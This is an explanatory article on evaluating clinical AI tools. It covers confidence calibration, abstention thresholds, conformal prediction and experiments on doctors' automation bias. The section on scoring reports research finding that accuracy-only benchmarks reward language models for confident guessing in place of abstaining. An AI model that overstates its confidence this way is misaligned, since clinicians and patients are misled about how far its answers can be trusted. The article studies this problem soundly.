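Training can make a model's stated confidence more informative. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) compared two diagnosis models that label their confidence low, medium or high. In the baseline model, accuracy was about the same under all three labels. A different training method made accuracy rise with each label and cut confident errors from 17.4% of answers to 3.1%, although the test had only 50 cases, run five times each. On a hard maths test, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that accuracy barely varied with stated confidence in leading models other than OpenAI's, and that extra training made a Qwen3 model's stated confidence much more useful.

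There is less evidence on retrieval tools. Setiawan's small models were very confident when they answered from memory, although most of those answers were wrong. A false passage may also make a model more confident. Testers who run the same questions with a current paragraph, an outdated one and none should therefore record the model's confidence each time.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

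*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring models encourages confident errors. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

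The errors start in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out ones it hasn't seen. The researchers prove that, under simplified conditions, a model at this stage will invent such facts at a rate roughly equal to or above the share that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once, about 20% or more of its answers about birthdays will be wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but accuracy scores discourage that.

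Their remedy is to put a penalty for errors in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L, a model with a chance p of being right should answer only if

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, which means p > L ÷ (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

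A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the change would affect which methods look good. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered 4,326 factual questions. The researchers then added a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed.

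Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% with the safeguard, but the published scores imply that its wrong answers also fell, from about 28% to 9% of questions. A developer judged on accuracy would drop the safeguard. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the instructions stated the penalty, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

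Kalai and colleagues themselves raise the objection that real users rarely give a confidence threshold with their questions. A model could learn to abstain when exam instructions include a penalty for wrong answers and still guess when a doctor asks a plain question. Scoring answers as right, wrong or abstained also leaves out useful replies such as "I would guess X, but check the medication list".

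Scoring may not be the main cause either. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), DeVilling argues that training on human ratings rewards fluent assertions over justified ones. If so, changing the benchmarks would leave part of the problem unsolved. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, accepts in its plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

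Stating a threshold may also do little unless the model has learned to use it. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt to train models on thresholds in the prompt did not make them behave differently at different thresholds. The paper proposes a training method meant to fix this.

The argument about incentives is mathematically sound, and the experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look bad. Neither shows how much less a model would guess if its developers had used other scores throughout training. A hospital can apply its own penalty for errors when it compares tools, without waiting for that evidence.

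### Setting an abstention threshold

If a tool's confidence ranks its answers reasonably well, the hospital can choose a level below which the tool abstains. It runs the tool on cases with known answers, none of them used in training, and works out coverage and risk at each level. Suppose 1,000 cases give these results:

| Answer only if confidence is at least | Answers given | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
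|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2% |
| 90% | 600 | 24 | 60% | 4% |
| 80% | 800 | 64 | 80% | 8% |
| No threshold | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |

A hospital that accepts one error in 20 answers might choose a confidence threshold of 90%. But with 24 errors in 600 answers, the true risk could plausibly be 5.6%, above the hospital's 5% limit. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one also makes the result look better than it is, so the hospital should check its choice on fresh cases. The resulting risk estimate covers only the cases the tool answers, and it applies to future patients only if they come from the same mix as the test cases.

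### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee. Instead of one answer with a confidence figure, the tool returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. The common version works like this:

1. Choose the share of misses to allow, α. Here it is 10%.
2. Collect n calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training. Here n is 99.
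3. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the tool gave to the right answer. A high score means the right answer surprised the tool.
4. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 90th. Call it q.
5. For a new case, return every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.85, the tool returns every answer to which it assigns a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with a 5% estimated risk of a bleed, it returns only "no bleed". At 20%, it returns both answers, and the hospital can treat that as an abstention.

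The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. When the new patient's score is ranked with those of the 99 calibration patients, it is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The tool's probabilities don't need to be calibrated, although poor ones produce larger, less useful sets.

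The 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose again that 80% of records are complete. The sets could contain the right answer for every patient with a complete record but for only half of the others, since 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. Calibrating separately on complete and incomplete records would give each group its own guarantee, but only if someone knows which records are incomplete and has enough of them. With fewer than nine calibration cases in a group, the method can't guarantee 90% for that group without returning every possible answer.

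The guarantee also doesn't cover the single answers that a doctor is most likely to act on. When the only options are "bleed" and "no bleed", a set containing both can't be wrong, so every miss occurs when the tool returns one answer. If half the patients get both answers and the overall miss rate is 10%, the tool is wrong for 20% of the patients who get a single answer.

A shift in the data means that new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. If the tool moves to a ward where half the records are incomplete, the sets above contain the right answer only 75% of the time. The constant "80%" in the earlier example would be just as misleading there, because accuracy would be 65%. If only the mix of patients has changed and the hospital knows the new mix, it can reweight the calibration cases to match. A revised guideline changes the right answers, so the hospital would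 need new labels.

### When one error costs more than another

A tool that estimates a risk also needs a level at which someone should act. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, start from a formula that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1980:

Threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Harm is how much worse off treatment leaves someone who doesn't need it, and benefit is how much better off it leaves someone who does. If missing a bleed is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 5%. A patient with an 8% risk should have a scan, even though he probably has no bleed and a screen might reasonably label his risk low.

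Telling a language model how serious each kind of error is does not reliably make it adjust its answers correctly. Liu and colleagues gave four models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families short descriptions of 768 women and asked whether each had a high or low risk of diabetes. They also told the models how serious a missed case was relative to a false alarm, using 11 ratios and three wordings. The models should have answered "high" more readily when missed cases were described as worse, and less readily when false alarms were. The answers shifted correctly in both directions and in the right order in only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording. More often, a larger number shifted the answers the same way regardless of which error it described.

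The models' internal activity contained enough information to estimate risk about as well as conventional statistical methods. This suggests it would be safer to get a probability from the tool and apply the threshold in ordinary software, where the hospital can see and change it. The models are old and answered in one word without working through the problem, so newer ones may handle stated costs better.

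When a tool should abstain also depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than passing the case on. Suppose a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as passing the case to a senior doctor, who always gets it right. The tool should answer only if its chance of being wrong is less than 1 in 20, which requires more than 95% confidence. At night, when the only senior doctor is busy in theatre, suppose a wrong answer is only four times as bad as passing the case on. The threshold then drops to 75%. Both thresholds assume calibrated confidence. If the tool overstates its confidence by 40 points on incomplete records, an answer at 96% is right only 56% of the time, so the hospital should either set a separate threshold for those patients or have the tool request the missing fact.

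## Automation bias: when people follow wrong advice

Some wrong answers will get past any threshold a hospital sets, and the person using the tool has to catch them. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that people don't always review AI output effectively or consistently. In experiments, doctors follow much of the wrong advice they see. It is harder to say how often the advice makes them give up an answer they would otherwise have got right, and the published figures depend heavily on how researchers count these cases.

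### What counts as automation bias

The doctor who sent the man with the head injury home followed wrong advice, but that is automation bias only if she let it override contrary evidence or her own correct judgement. It would have been automation bias if, for example, he had told her he took a blood thinner and she had still gone by the "low risk" on the screen. If she had no sign that he took one, she simply had wrong information from the tool.

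Following a tool's advice can be reasonable even when the advice turns out to be wrong. If a tool has been right for 97% of similar patients and nothing about this one looks odd, trusting it is justified, even though doing so will lead to a few errors. Inattention can also lead to the same mistakes. A doctor with six other patients waiting might forget to ask about medication even without a tool, so testers need to see how doctors do at the same pace without one. And if she would have accepted the same advice from a colleague, the problem is how people take advice from any source.

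Acting on a tool's wrong advice is an error of commission, while failing to act because the tool raised no flag is an error of omission. Although the doctor's mistake was not ordering a scan, it was an error of commission because she followed an explicit answer from the tool. If the tool only sounded an alarm for high-risk patients and had not sounded one for this patient, the same decision would have been an error of omission.

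Errors of omission are hard to catch because there is nothing on the screen to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test with AI errors.

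### Counting the answers people change

To see what a tool does to people's decisions, testers need to know what each person would have answered without it. Two rates then describe how people respond when they and the tool disagree. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is

cases where the person switched to the tool's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the tool right

and relative self-reliance (RSR) is

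cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ cases where the person was right and the tool wrong

RAIR and RSR should both be as high as possible. A person who always follows the tool has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, while a person who always ignores it has a RAIR of zero and an RSR of 100%. A harmful reversal is when a person gives up a right answer for the tool's wrong one.

Suppose a group of doctors gets 70 of 100 cases right unaided. Two tools each get 80 of the cases right when tested alone.

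| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors wrong, tool right | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong answers the tool fixed | 15 | 30 |
| Doctors right, tool wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Right answers the tool broke | 3 | 18 |
| **Right with the tool** | **82** | **82** |
| RAIR | 75% | 100% |
| RSR | 70% | 10% |

With either tool, the doctors get 82 cases right (70 + 15 − 3, or 70 + 30 − 18). But Tool B causes six times as many harmful reversals, so 18 patients get a wrong diagnosis that they would not have got without it.

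A hospital that cares only about total errors could consider the two tools equal, but that would change if the tools got worse. Suppose late medication lists leave each tool wrong on 40 of the 70 cases the doctors get right on their own, and right on only 15 of the 30 they get wrong. If the doctors rely on the tools as before, those with Tool A get about 69 cases right and those with Tool B get 49. Tool B could also help doctors more. If they could tell exactly when to follow it, they would get all 100 of the original cases right, compared with 90 for Tool A. A hospital using Tool B would therefore gain a lot by finding out why its doctors follow the tool so readily.

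### How a seeded-error experiment works

In normal use, nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong. Testers get round this by placing the errors themselves:

1. They collect cases with known answers, at a level of difficulty that the people in the test can handle.
2. For some cases, they replace the tool's right advice with a plausible wrong answer. A trained person should be able to spot the error, or the test measures only whether people can be misinformed.
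3. They decide at random who sees wrong advice on which cases, and they shuffle the order so that nobody can guess the pattern.
4. They find out how people answer without the tool.
5. Each person sees the advice and gives a final answer.
6. Markers who don't know what advice anyone saw score the answers.
7. The testers count the harmful reversals and the corrections, and work out RAIR and RSR.

Step 4 is the hardest. Testers can ask people for an answer just before showing them the advice, to see whether they change their minds. But committing to an answer first may make people more resistant to bad advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. If a hospital's tool shows its answer as soon as the record opens, a test that asks for the doctor's opinion first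 will probably make doctors look less reliant on the tool than they are.

Testers can instead have the same people read the same cases with and without the tool, several weeks apart. People can then use the tool as they normally would, but they don't always give the same answer twice, so some apparent reversals will be due to chance. Using a separate control group also preserves normal use and avoids this problem, but it shows only how much accuracy the group lost, not which answers the advice changed.

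### Two experiments with seeded errors

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

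| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the middle column includes any help the radiologists got from right ones. The readings also had no consequences for patients, and users would probably soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong on 30% of cases.

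Qazi and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model in 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's own recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, trained doctors should have been able to identify these errors.

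Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which the participant's first-choice diagnosis was right was 18.3 percentage points lower with flawed recommendations.

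The loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points. If that figure averages all six cases, as the design suggests, and the three sound cases were unaffected, the loss on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. Consulting the model was also optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

Training did not make these physicians immune to automation bias. Every participant had received it, so whether it helped at all is unknown. Qazi, Ali and colleagues have since tested warning signals as another safeguard in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

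### Would bad advice from a colleague do the same?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that its result resembles the effect of bad information from any source. A physician who reads a mistaken referral letter may also reach the wrong diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias.

The trial can't resolve this objection, because both of its groups received advice and knew it came from ChatGPT. Resolving it would require a group that receives the same flawed recommendations, word for word, but believes they come from a senior colleague. Another group with no advice would show how much of the loss comes from bad advice and how much from the absence of good advice. Suppose physicians scored 75% unaided, 65% with a colleague's bad advice and 60% with the same advice from an AI. Bad advice from either source would then account for 10 points of the loss, and attributing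 it to an AI would account for another 5.

An unaided group makes it possible to separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of helpful advice. In an older study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, according to McKnight's Senior Living. It rose by 2.9 points with a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased one, to 61.7% (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*). Comparing only the two models would have shown a loss of 14.2 points, about a fifth of which was help that clinicians did not get from the biased model. If sound recommendations helped the physicians in Pakistan more than that, a smaller share of their loss was harm.

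Sánchez cites some direct evidence for the reply, from an experiment in which physicians saw the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels. This makes the reply plausible, but one experiment that varied the label doesn't show how people respond to a fluent model they can question.

The source of bad advice makes no difference to the patient, but it affects how the hospital should fix the problem. If doctors are too ready to accept advice from anyone, a course on how language models fail is unlikely to help much. A tool can also do more damage than a mistaken colleague, even if people trust both equally, because it can give the same wrong answer to every doctor who asks.

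### Twelve harmful reversals in 5,264 readings

A large trial had much more reassuring results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases with and without the team's own AI model, four weeks apart and in random order, which produced 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones 4.4.

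The study planted no errors in the model's predictions. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate the problem. The other 12 were harmful reversals, in which the pathologist had been right without the model and was wrong with it. By comparison, pathologists replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one in 477 readings.

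Whether 12 is a small number depends on the denominator:

| Count | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 harmful reversals | All 5,264 readings | 0.2% |
| 12 harmful reversals | 120 readings with a wrong prediction | 10% |
| 12 harmful reversals | Readings where the pathologist was right unaided and the model wrong (39 at most) | At least 31% |
| 93 matches with a wrong prediction | 120 readings with a wrong prediction | 77.5% |

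The first row shows how much harm the model did under the trial's conditions, which is what a hospital manager would want to know. The third row shows how well the pathologists resisted bad advice when their own answer was right, with an RSR of at most 69%. They were not especially good at this, but the situation seldom arose because the model was rarely wrong, and when it was, they were usually wrong too.

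All eight pathologists read every case, so the 120 readings with wrong predictions probably come from just 15 cases, which makes the evidence weaker than the number of readings suggests. Some of the 12 reversals may also be due to chance, because the pathologists went from right to wrong in another 20 readings, and the prediction on the screen was right in at least 19 of those.

The trial can't show whether the model contributed to the 81 errors that pathologists also made without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) compared groups of consultations to measure how often doctors make the same error as an AI without seeing its suggestion. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but showed its suggestions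 in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 38.8% of consultations where the suggestion was hidden and 55.8% where it was visible.

So well over half of the apparent over-reliance would probably have happened anyway, because doctors and software both make more mistakes on difficult cases. The remaining 17 points could be chance (P = 0.09), and a trial this small could easily miss a real effect or exaggerate one. The assistant did help overall, with the right diagnosis among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without, though the doctors without it had no other reference. The assistant's maker was involved in the study, and the assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

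### How often the advice is wrong

The experiments differ enormously in how much bad advice people saw. It was 30% of the main test in the mammography study, half the cases for the group with flawed recommendations in Qazi and colleagues' trial, and 2.3% of readings in the lung trial. Overall losses from studies like these can't be compared directly. The expected number of harmful reversals in 1,000 cases is

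1,000 × share of cases where the person would be right and the tool is wrong × (1 − RSR)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which people keep a correct initial answer after receiving wrong advice. With an RSR of 70%, 1,000 decisions would include 3 harmful reversals if such cases make up 1% of the total and 60 if they make up 20%, even though people are equally easy to mislead in both settings.

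The share can differ greatly between tasks for the same tool. In a separate test on new patients, Guo and colleagues used their model to predict from the main tumour whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes. It wrongly predicted spread in 95 of the 300 patients who had none and missed it in 8 of the 86 who had it, an overall error rate of 27%. A hospital that knew only the 0.2% figure from the trial with pathologists could badly misjudge the risk of using the model for this second task.

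Experiments use high error rates to reduce the number of readings they need. To observe 100 responses to wrong advice from a tool that errs 2.3% of the time, testers need more than 4,300 readings, but only 200 if they seed errors in half the cases. A hospital could measure RSR in a seeded test and then put the tool's real error rate into the formula. The estimate would be rough, because people may respond differently when errors are rare. They will probably check a suggestion if the last three were absurd, but may not if the last 300 were good.

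### Ignoring good advice

People also lose accuracy by ignoring a tool that is right. In the lung trial, the model's prediction was right in 97.7% of readings, but the pathologists who could see it were right in 91.7%. Judging by these figures, they gave a wrong diagnosis in about 340 readings where the prediction on the screen was right, far more than the 12 harmful reversals. Making these pathologists more sceptical of the model could easily have caused more wrong diagnoses than it prevented.

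Accurate AI advice may not improve people's decisions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays. For each patient, they saw the image alone or with the AI's estimated probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' average accuracy, but seeing the AI's estimates didn't, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

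The radiologists' own estimates moved towards the AI's, so they hadn't ignored it. They did better with the AI when its predictions were very confident and worse when its predictions were uncertain. Radiologists who were unsure of their own judgement also did better with it, while those who were confident did worse.

Agarwal and colleagues compare this behaviour with Bayesian updating, the mathematically correct way to revise a probability given new evidence. They call it automation bias when people give the AI's information too much weight relative to their own, and automation neglect when they give it too little. On average, these radiologists gave it too little. They also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same image.

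Suppose one patient in ten has a certain disease, and a particular shadow on the X-ray is six times as likely in patients who have it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the odds of disease from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. If the AI's advice is based only on the same shadow, it adds no information. A radiologist who counts the advice as new evidence multiplies the odds by six again, to 36:9, a probability of 80%.

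The researchers show mathematically that people who merely give the AI too little weight are still better off with it than without it, but double counting can leave them worse off. They conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. That is a strong conclusion to draw from an image classifier published in 2019, especially since the "right" answers were the pooled opinions of five experienced radiologists, not confirmed diagnoses. But radiologists could make the same mistakes with a much better model.

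Counting how often people agree with a tool doesn't show how often it changed their minds. If a doctor and a tool agree on 81 cases in 100, the doctor might have given 75 of those answers anyway. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) therefore propose measuring influence, a tool's capacity to change the user's mind. They applied their measures to more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Agreement reached 81%, but the effect on the quality of decisions varied a lot and was greatest for X-rays. For MRI scans, clinicians tended to stick to their first answers, which limited what the AI could contribute.

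### Outside medicine

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to Sánchez, and its definition isn't specific to doctors. But the figures above all come from medicine, and a radiologist's RSR is weak evidence of how a lawyer would treat a made-up precedent.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, consultants with AI assistance did 19 percentage points worse than those without it. This is the largest result here from outside medicine, and it is in the same direction as the medical results. The drop doesn't show how many consultants abandoned a right answer, since some may never have formed one.

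Siddique writes about safety engineering, where engineers try to list everything that could go wrong with a machine before anyone uses it. Language models now draft such lists. In one test that Siddique cites, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. Siddique is more concerned about hazards that the draft leaves out, which lead to errors of omission. Siddique argues that a draft steers engineers towards the kinds of hazard it already contains, takes up their time with checking, and makes them doubt any hazard they find that isn't in it. Managers who see the draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

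In Siddique's model these effects multiply. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 60 of the 100 hazards that the draft misses. If the draft's framing leaves her able to think of 80% of those, checking leaves her time to look for half of the rest, and self-doubt makes her drop a quarter of what she finds, she reports

60 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 18

These numbers are invented, and Siddique's own figures, such as engineers spending 60–70% of their effort on checking the draft, are estimates. The model hasn't been tested against real safety analyses, but an engineering firm could run an experiment cheaply. Testers remove five known hazards from the tool's draft. One group starts from that draft, while another lists the hazards first and then asks the tool for gaps. The firm then counts how many of the five each group finds.

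### What reliance measures leave out

RAIR and RSR assume that a person either accepts or rejects the tool's answer. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that clinical work is rarely so simple. A doctor may follow part of a recommendation, or take an idea from it and reach a different conclusion. The tool's task is often only a small part of what the doctor is trying to do, and its answer may arrive earlier or later in her work than it did in the experiment. An alert that appears after the doctor has ordered the treatment is useless, even if she trusts it. People also use these tools in ways that no reliance measure covers, such as explaining a decision to a patient or a colleague.

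The researchers apply this argument to wrong advice too. A tool's incorrect diagnosis might prompt a doctor to run a test or book an early follow-up, and the patient could end up better off. An experiment that records only the diagnosis would count this as harm. A doctor could also reject a wrong diagnosis and get a perfect RSR without doing anything useful for the patient.

Sivaraman and colleagues don't want to abandon reliance measures, and their paper argues that these measures can mislead but doesn't test how often they do. The measures work well when a tool gives one answer to one question, as in the lung trial, but much less well when a doctor talks through a case with a language model. Testers can partly answer the objection by recording what people do as well as what they conclude. For the man with the head injury, they would note whether the doctor ordered a scan or asked about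 his medication, even if she agreed with the tool that his risk was low.

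## Whether citations, confidence displays and explanations help people catch errors

The doctor who sent the man with the head injury home saw "low risk" and an answer that no scan was needed. A supplier could add a link to the guideline, a confidence figure or a written explanation. These additions are meant to help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Experiments with clinicians provide better evidence for the first effect than for the second. In one study, doctors were much more likely to give up a right answer when a source seemed to support the tool's wrong one.

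### What a signal has to do

A signal is anything beside an answer that helps the reader judge it. It can help only if it differs between right and wrong answers and the reader can see the difference. Suppose a tool is right on a share p of cases, and the signal appears on a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Then

share of answers with the signal that are right = a × p ÷ [a × p + b × (1 − p)]

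If a and b are equal, the result is p, which the reader could have known without the signal. When a retrieval tool puts a link under every answer, a and b are both 100%, so the presence of a link doesn't help a doctor tell right answers from wrong ones. She has to open the link and decide whether the passage supports the answer, and her verdict becomes the signal. If the guideline is outdated, even a careful verdict would mislead her, because the old paragraph does say that no scan is needed.

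A signal can also be informative but too subtle for people to use. If a tool shows 99% confidence when it is right and 98% when it is wrong, a doctor who sees one patient at a time would never notice the pattern.

### Citations: 46 doctors and 736 decisions

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether citations help doctors judge CORA, a tool that answers questions about skin disease. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook, and a language model checks whether the passages contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, it rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. A second model then answers from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used.

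The 46 doctors worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. They rated each passage as supporting that answer or not, then kept or changed their own answer. The invitation didn't mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The published counts imply that in six of those 23, the doctor dropped a right answer that CORA had also given, so only 17 were harmful reversals in the strict sense. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 64.3% and relative self-reliance (RSR) was 64.6%, but both depended heavily on what the doctor thought of the sources.

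| Doctor's view of the sources | Doctor wrong at first, CORA right | Doctor right at first, CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer (76.9%) | 8 of 23 kept the right answer (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 switched to the right answer (34.0%) | 23 of 25 kept the right answer (92.0%) |

When a source seemed to support the advice, doctors followed correct advice more than twice as often, but their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 34.8%.

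Their verdicts did help separate right answers from wrong ones. Three doctors each rated 192 of the questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of those where at least two of the three found a supportive source, and on 65.8% of the rest. These figures imply that about 85% of CORA's right answers seemed supported, as did about 46% of its wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and that doctors didn't reliably distinguish such passages from ones that contained it.

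The doctors usually had good reason to trust CORA. When either the doctor or CORA, but not both, was right at first and a source seemed supportive, CORA was right in 121 of 144 decisions. When no source seemed supportive, CORA was still right in 50 of 75, and the doctors kept 33 wrong answers that they could have corrected. The counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of all the decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it every time. Copying would be a bad policy with a tool that is wrong more often, and the study's questions favoured CORA.

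### What the CORA study leaves open

The questions came from a set of 4,855, of which the researchers kept only the 2,207 (45.5%) for which CORA rated the retrieved text as sufficient. On those, retrieval raised GPT-5's accuracy from 92.7% to 93.0% and that of Gemma 3, the weakest model tested, from 76.9% to 85.5%. The gains were larger on questions from case reports published after the models' training cutoffs, at 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 22.7 for Gemma 3. But that comparison also left out more than half of the questions, and a hospital's tool has to handle those too.

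The 34.8% figure is based on 23 decisions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The plausible range for unsupported answers starts at 79%, so the two rates probably differ, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The cause of the gap is also unclear, because the researchers didn't randomize which answers would look well supported. The doctors rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor who was unsure of her own answer may have been readier to find support for CORA's, in which case her rating was partly a result of changing her mind. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and no group reconsidered the questions without seeing CORA's answers, so some of the 11.8-point gain may come from thinking again.

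The doctors read the sources under unusually good conditions. The software highlighted the sentences relevant to the question, and the doctors had to rate every passage before moving on. A doctor on a busy ward may not open any of the links. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so the study can't show how much more doctors would trust a weak passage if it came with a respected name.

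### A traffic light for confidence

Qazi and colleagues' first trial found that trained doctors did worse with flawed recommendations. In their second, they tested a confidence display. They gave 72 doctors six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests, a confidence figure for each case and a traffic-light signal.

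According to the trial's registry entry, Qazi and colleagues planned to set the light using the average of three language models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. One of the three models is GPT-5.1 itself. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the test accuracy were 85%, an average of 80% would give red and 90% orange.

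Doctors with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their diagnostic reasoning (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a confidence display can help, because the researchers assigned it at random. But the abstract of the preprint, posted in June 2026, doesn't give separate figures for sound and flawed advice. If the score covers all six cases, a gain of about this size could come from a 20-point rise on the flawed ones and a 5-point fall on the sound ones. With those effects, the display would lower doctors' average scores at a hospital where 2% of the advice is wrong.

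The light may also do better on planted errors than on natural ones. The researchers put the mistakes into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating some advice it might never have given. A model may rate its own mistakes highly, and the other two models may make the same ones. The doctors saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so we can't tell from the trial which of them helped.

### Hiding the tool's wrong answers

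A hospital could instead have the tool withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction, and usually assume that a person who gets no advice decides as they would without the tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

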